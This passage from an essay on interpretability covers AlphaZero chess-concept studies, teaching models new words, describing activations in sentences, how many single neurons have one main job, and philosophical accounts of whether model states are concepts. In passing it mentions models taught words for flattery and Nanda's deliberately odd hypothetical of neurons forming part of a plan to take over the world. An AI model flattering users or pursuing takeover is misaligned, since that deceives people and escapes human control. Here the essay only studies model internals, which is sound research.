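Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen later. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmasters found some of the combinations unnatural. Schut and colleagues say that anything more than a rough description would oversimplify such concepts.

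The improvement is promising, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. If they did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, as a child might learn what fits tightly before knowing a word for it. That would count against the acquisition claim for these concepts, although the players already had a large chess vocabulary that may have helped them.

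### New words for what models represent

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models share new words. Existing words reflect human categories, so calling a model's concept "deception" or "planning" may make it seem more familiar than it is. A new word could refer to a model's concept without implying that it fits a human category, or convey a human concept to the model more precisely.

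Researchers can add a word to a finished model by adding a token and training only that token's list of numbers. For example, they can train it on prompts that contain the new word, followed by answers of a certain length. The rest of the model stays the same, so the new word can work only by using what the model already represents. Hewitt's group tested a word for the length of an answer and another for more varied answers.

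Later that year, Hewitt, Kim and their colleagues taught models new words for qualities such as flattery and incorrectness, then asked the models what the words meant. They tested each definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. Some of the definitions passed.

The models also produced synonyms that make little sense to people. For a word that stood for one-sentence answers, a model suggested "lack", and asking it for a "lack" answer did make its replies shorter. An English word can affect a model in a way that no English speaker would predict, so a label that one model writes and another uses successfully might still mislead a human reader.

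These experiments show that a model can attach a new word to something it already represents. They provide less evidence about concepts that only models have, because the researchers chose the examples and usually already had a description of what the examples shared. The chess study started from the model's own concepts but didn't name them.

### Describing an activation in sentences

A short label has to describe a feature in every context. Other methods describe one activation at a time in whole sentences. Researchers copy an activation into a second model trained to answer questions such as "What is this text about?" or "What is the model planning to say?"

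These descriptions may sound convincing even when they reveal little. In 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues found that models could do well on common tests of these methods using only the original text, without seeing any activations. In other experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model already knew rather than what was in the activation. If an activation comes from a sentence about Paris, a description that mentions France may draw only on the describing model's knowledge that Paris is in France.

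A better test uses information that the text doesn't contain. Adam Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test in late 2025 with models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The model they used to describe activations could often recover the word from those models' activations. This shows that the descriptions can be informative, though a secret word is easier to check than a claim about why a model chose an answer.

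Another method, the natural language autoencoder, trains one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must carry much of the same information. But the description may still contain false details that the second model ignores, or the two models may come to use words in a sense that differs from the ordinary one.

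Models can sometimes describe their own activations. Hugging Face recounts an experiment in which researchers added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the right one in most trials. But the experiment is weak evidence that Claude could describe a concept that has no word, because the patterns came from the Jacobian lens and each one already matched a word.

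### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make the example famous, now argues in an essay that the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

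In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. Better tools explain part of the increase, and a different standard for what counts as one meaning may also contribute.

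Other studies support the general finding. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that it takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features to explain a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute the same word for unrelated reasons on different occasions, as the "John" neuron does.

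How many neurons have one job depends on how broadly one defines a job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The steps explain how one response grew out of another, but the letters "iy" and the idea of home repair are not one concept. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, similarly objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

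A neuron can have a single function that no single word describes. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that tracks feeling righteous when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. English speakers recognise that feeling at once, but they need a clause to describe it. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects can share. People can see these poses but rarely name them, and Cammarata finds the neurons easier to understand when he stops trying to describe them with groups of nouns.

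Tigges and colleagues tested whether longer descriptions are accurate. Using descriptions written by AI agents, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even the description "ships" would usually distinguish a passage about the Titanic from a random one. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the method could have repaired. They also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

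Most neurons seem describable, at least when they are strongly active, though many need a phrase or a sentence rather than a single word. But describing each neuron separately may not explain what they do together. Nanda gives the deliberately odd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models.

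### Whether these states are concepts

Even a perfect description of the Titanic neuron wouldn't show whether the model has a concept of the Titanic or only responds reliably to certain text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages between two people stranded on separate islands. It can imitate one of them in small talk. But when the other faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected any word to a bear or a stick.

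On a causal account, what people wrote about the Titanic connects the Titanic neuron to the ship, much as other speakers connected Putnam to elms. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that this kind of connection may be enough for a model's words to refer to things. The octopus intercepts words that have the same kind of connection to things, so on this view it might refer to bears while knowing very little about them.

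The neuron's weak activations create a further problem for the causal account. Steam engines also activate the neuron weakly, so it might represent the Titanic or something broader, such as travel in the steam age. In their 2023 paper on grounding, the connection between a representation and the world, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that training can give it this function. On this view, if training kept the neuron mainly because its strong activations helped with text about the Titanic, the neuron represents the ship.

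A critic can answer that training rewarded the model for predicting the word "Titanic", not for being right about a ship. Mollo and Millière reply that later training with human feedback can reward a model for accuracy, which depends on the world as well as on the text. They also argue that giving a model images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Their answer is plausible for a model as a whole, but it is hard to establish what training selected a particular neuron to do.

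Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of meaning comes from how internal states relate to each other, and that reference to the world is not essential. For example, people have concepts of things that don't exist. On this inferential account, the neuron would need to help the model conclude that the ship sank, that it hit an iceberg and that it no longer carries passengers. Researchers could test this by changing the neuron and checking whether all those answers change. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the concept is more likely to belong to a group of neurons than to one. The Jacobian lens pattern for "France" is a better candidate, because swapping it for the one for "China" sometimes changed several answers in the right way.

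On an ability account, a model's grasp of a concept depends on what the whole model can do. A text-only model can distinguish descriptions of the Titanic from descriptions of its sister ship and answer questions about both, but it can't recognise either in a photograph. It therefore has a partial grasp of the concept, as a blind person has of what a zebra looks like. InceptionV1 has the opposite limitation, since it can recognise a car in a picture but can't conclude that the car needs fuel. On this account, the neuron matters only as part of the mechanism behind the ability.

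Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald proposed a different test in 2024. The sentences in a library have meaning because people wrote them, and a language model's sentences might likewise get their meaning from human writers. But a model can invent a name for something new and keep using it consistently. If the name refers to that thing, its meaning can't come only from earlier writers, and the model may need something like an intention to use the name that way.

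Most of this dispute doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because it never learned from text. Its patterns concern chess positions, which it works with directly, and they help it choose between plans. An inferential theorist may still deny that choosing a move is reasoning in the required sense. On causal and ability accounts, however, the patterns are good candidates for concepts acquired without language.
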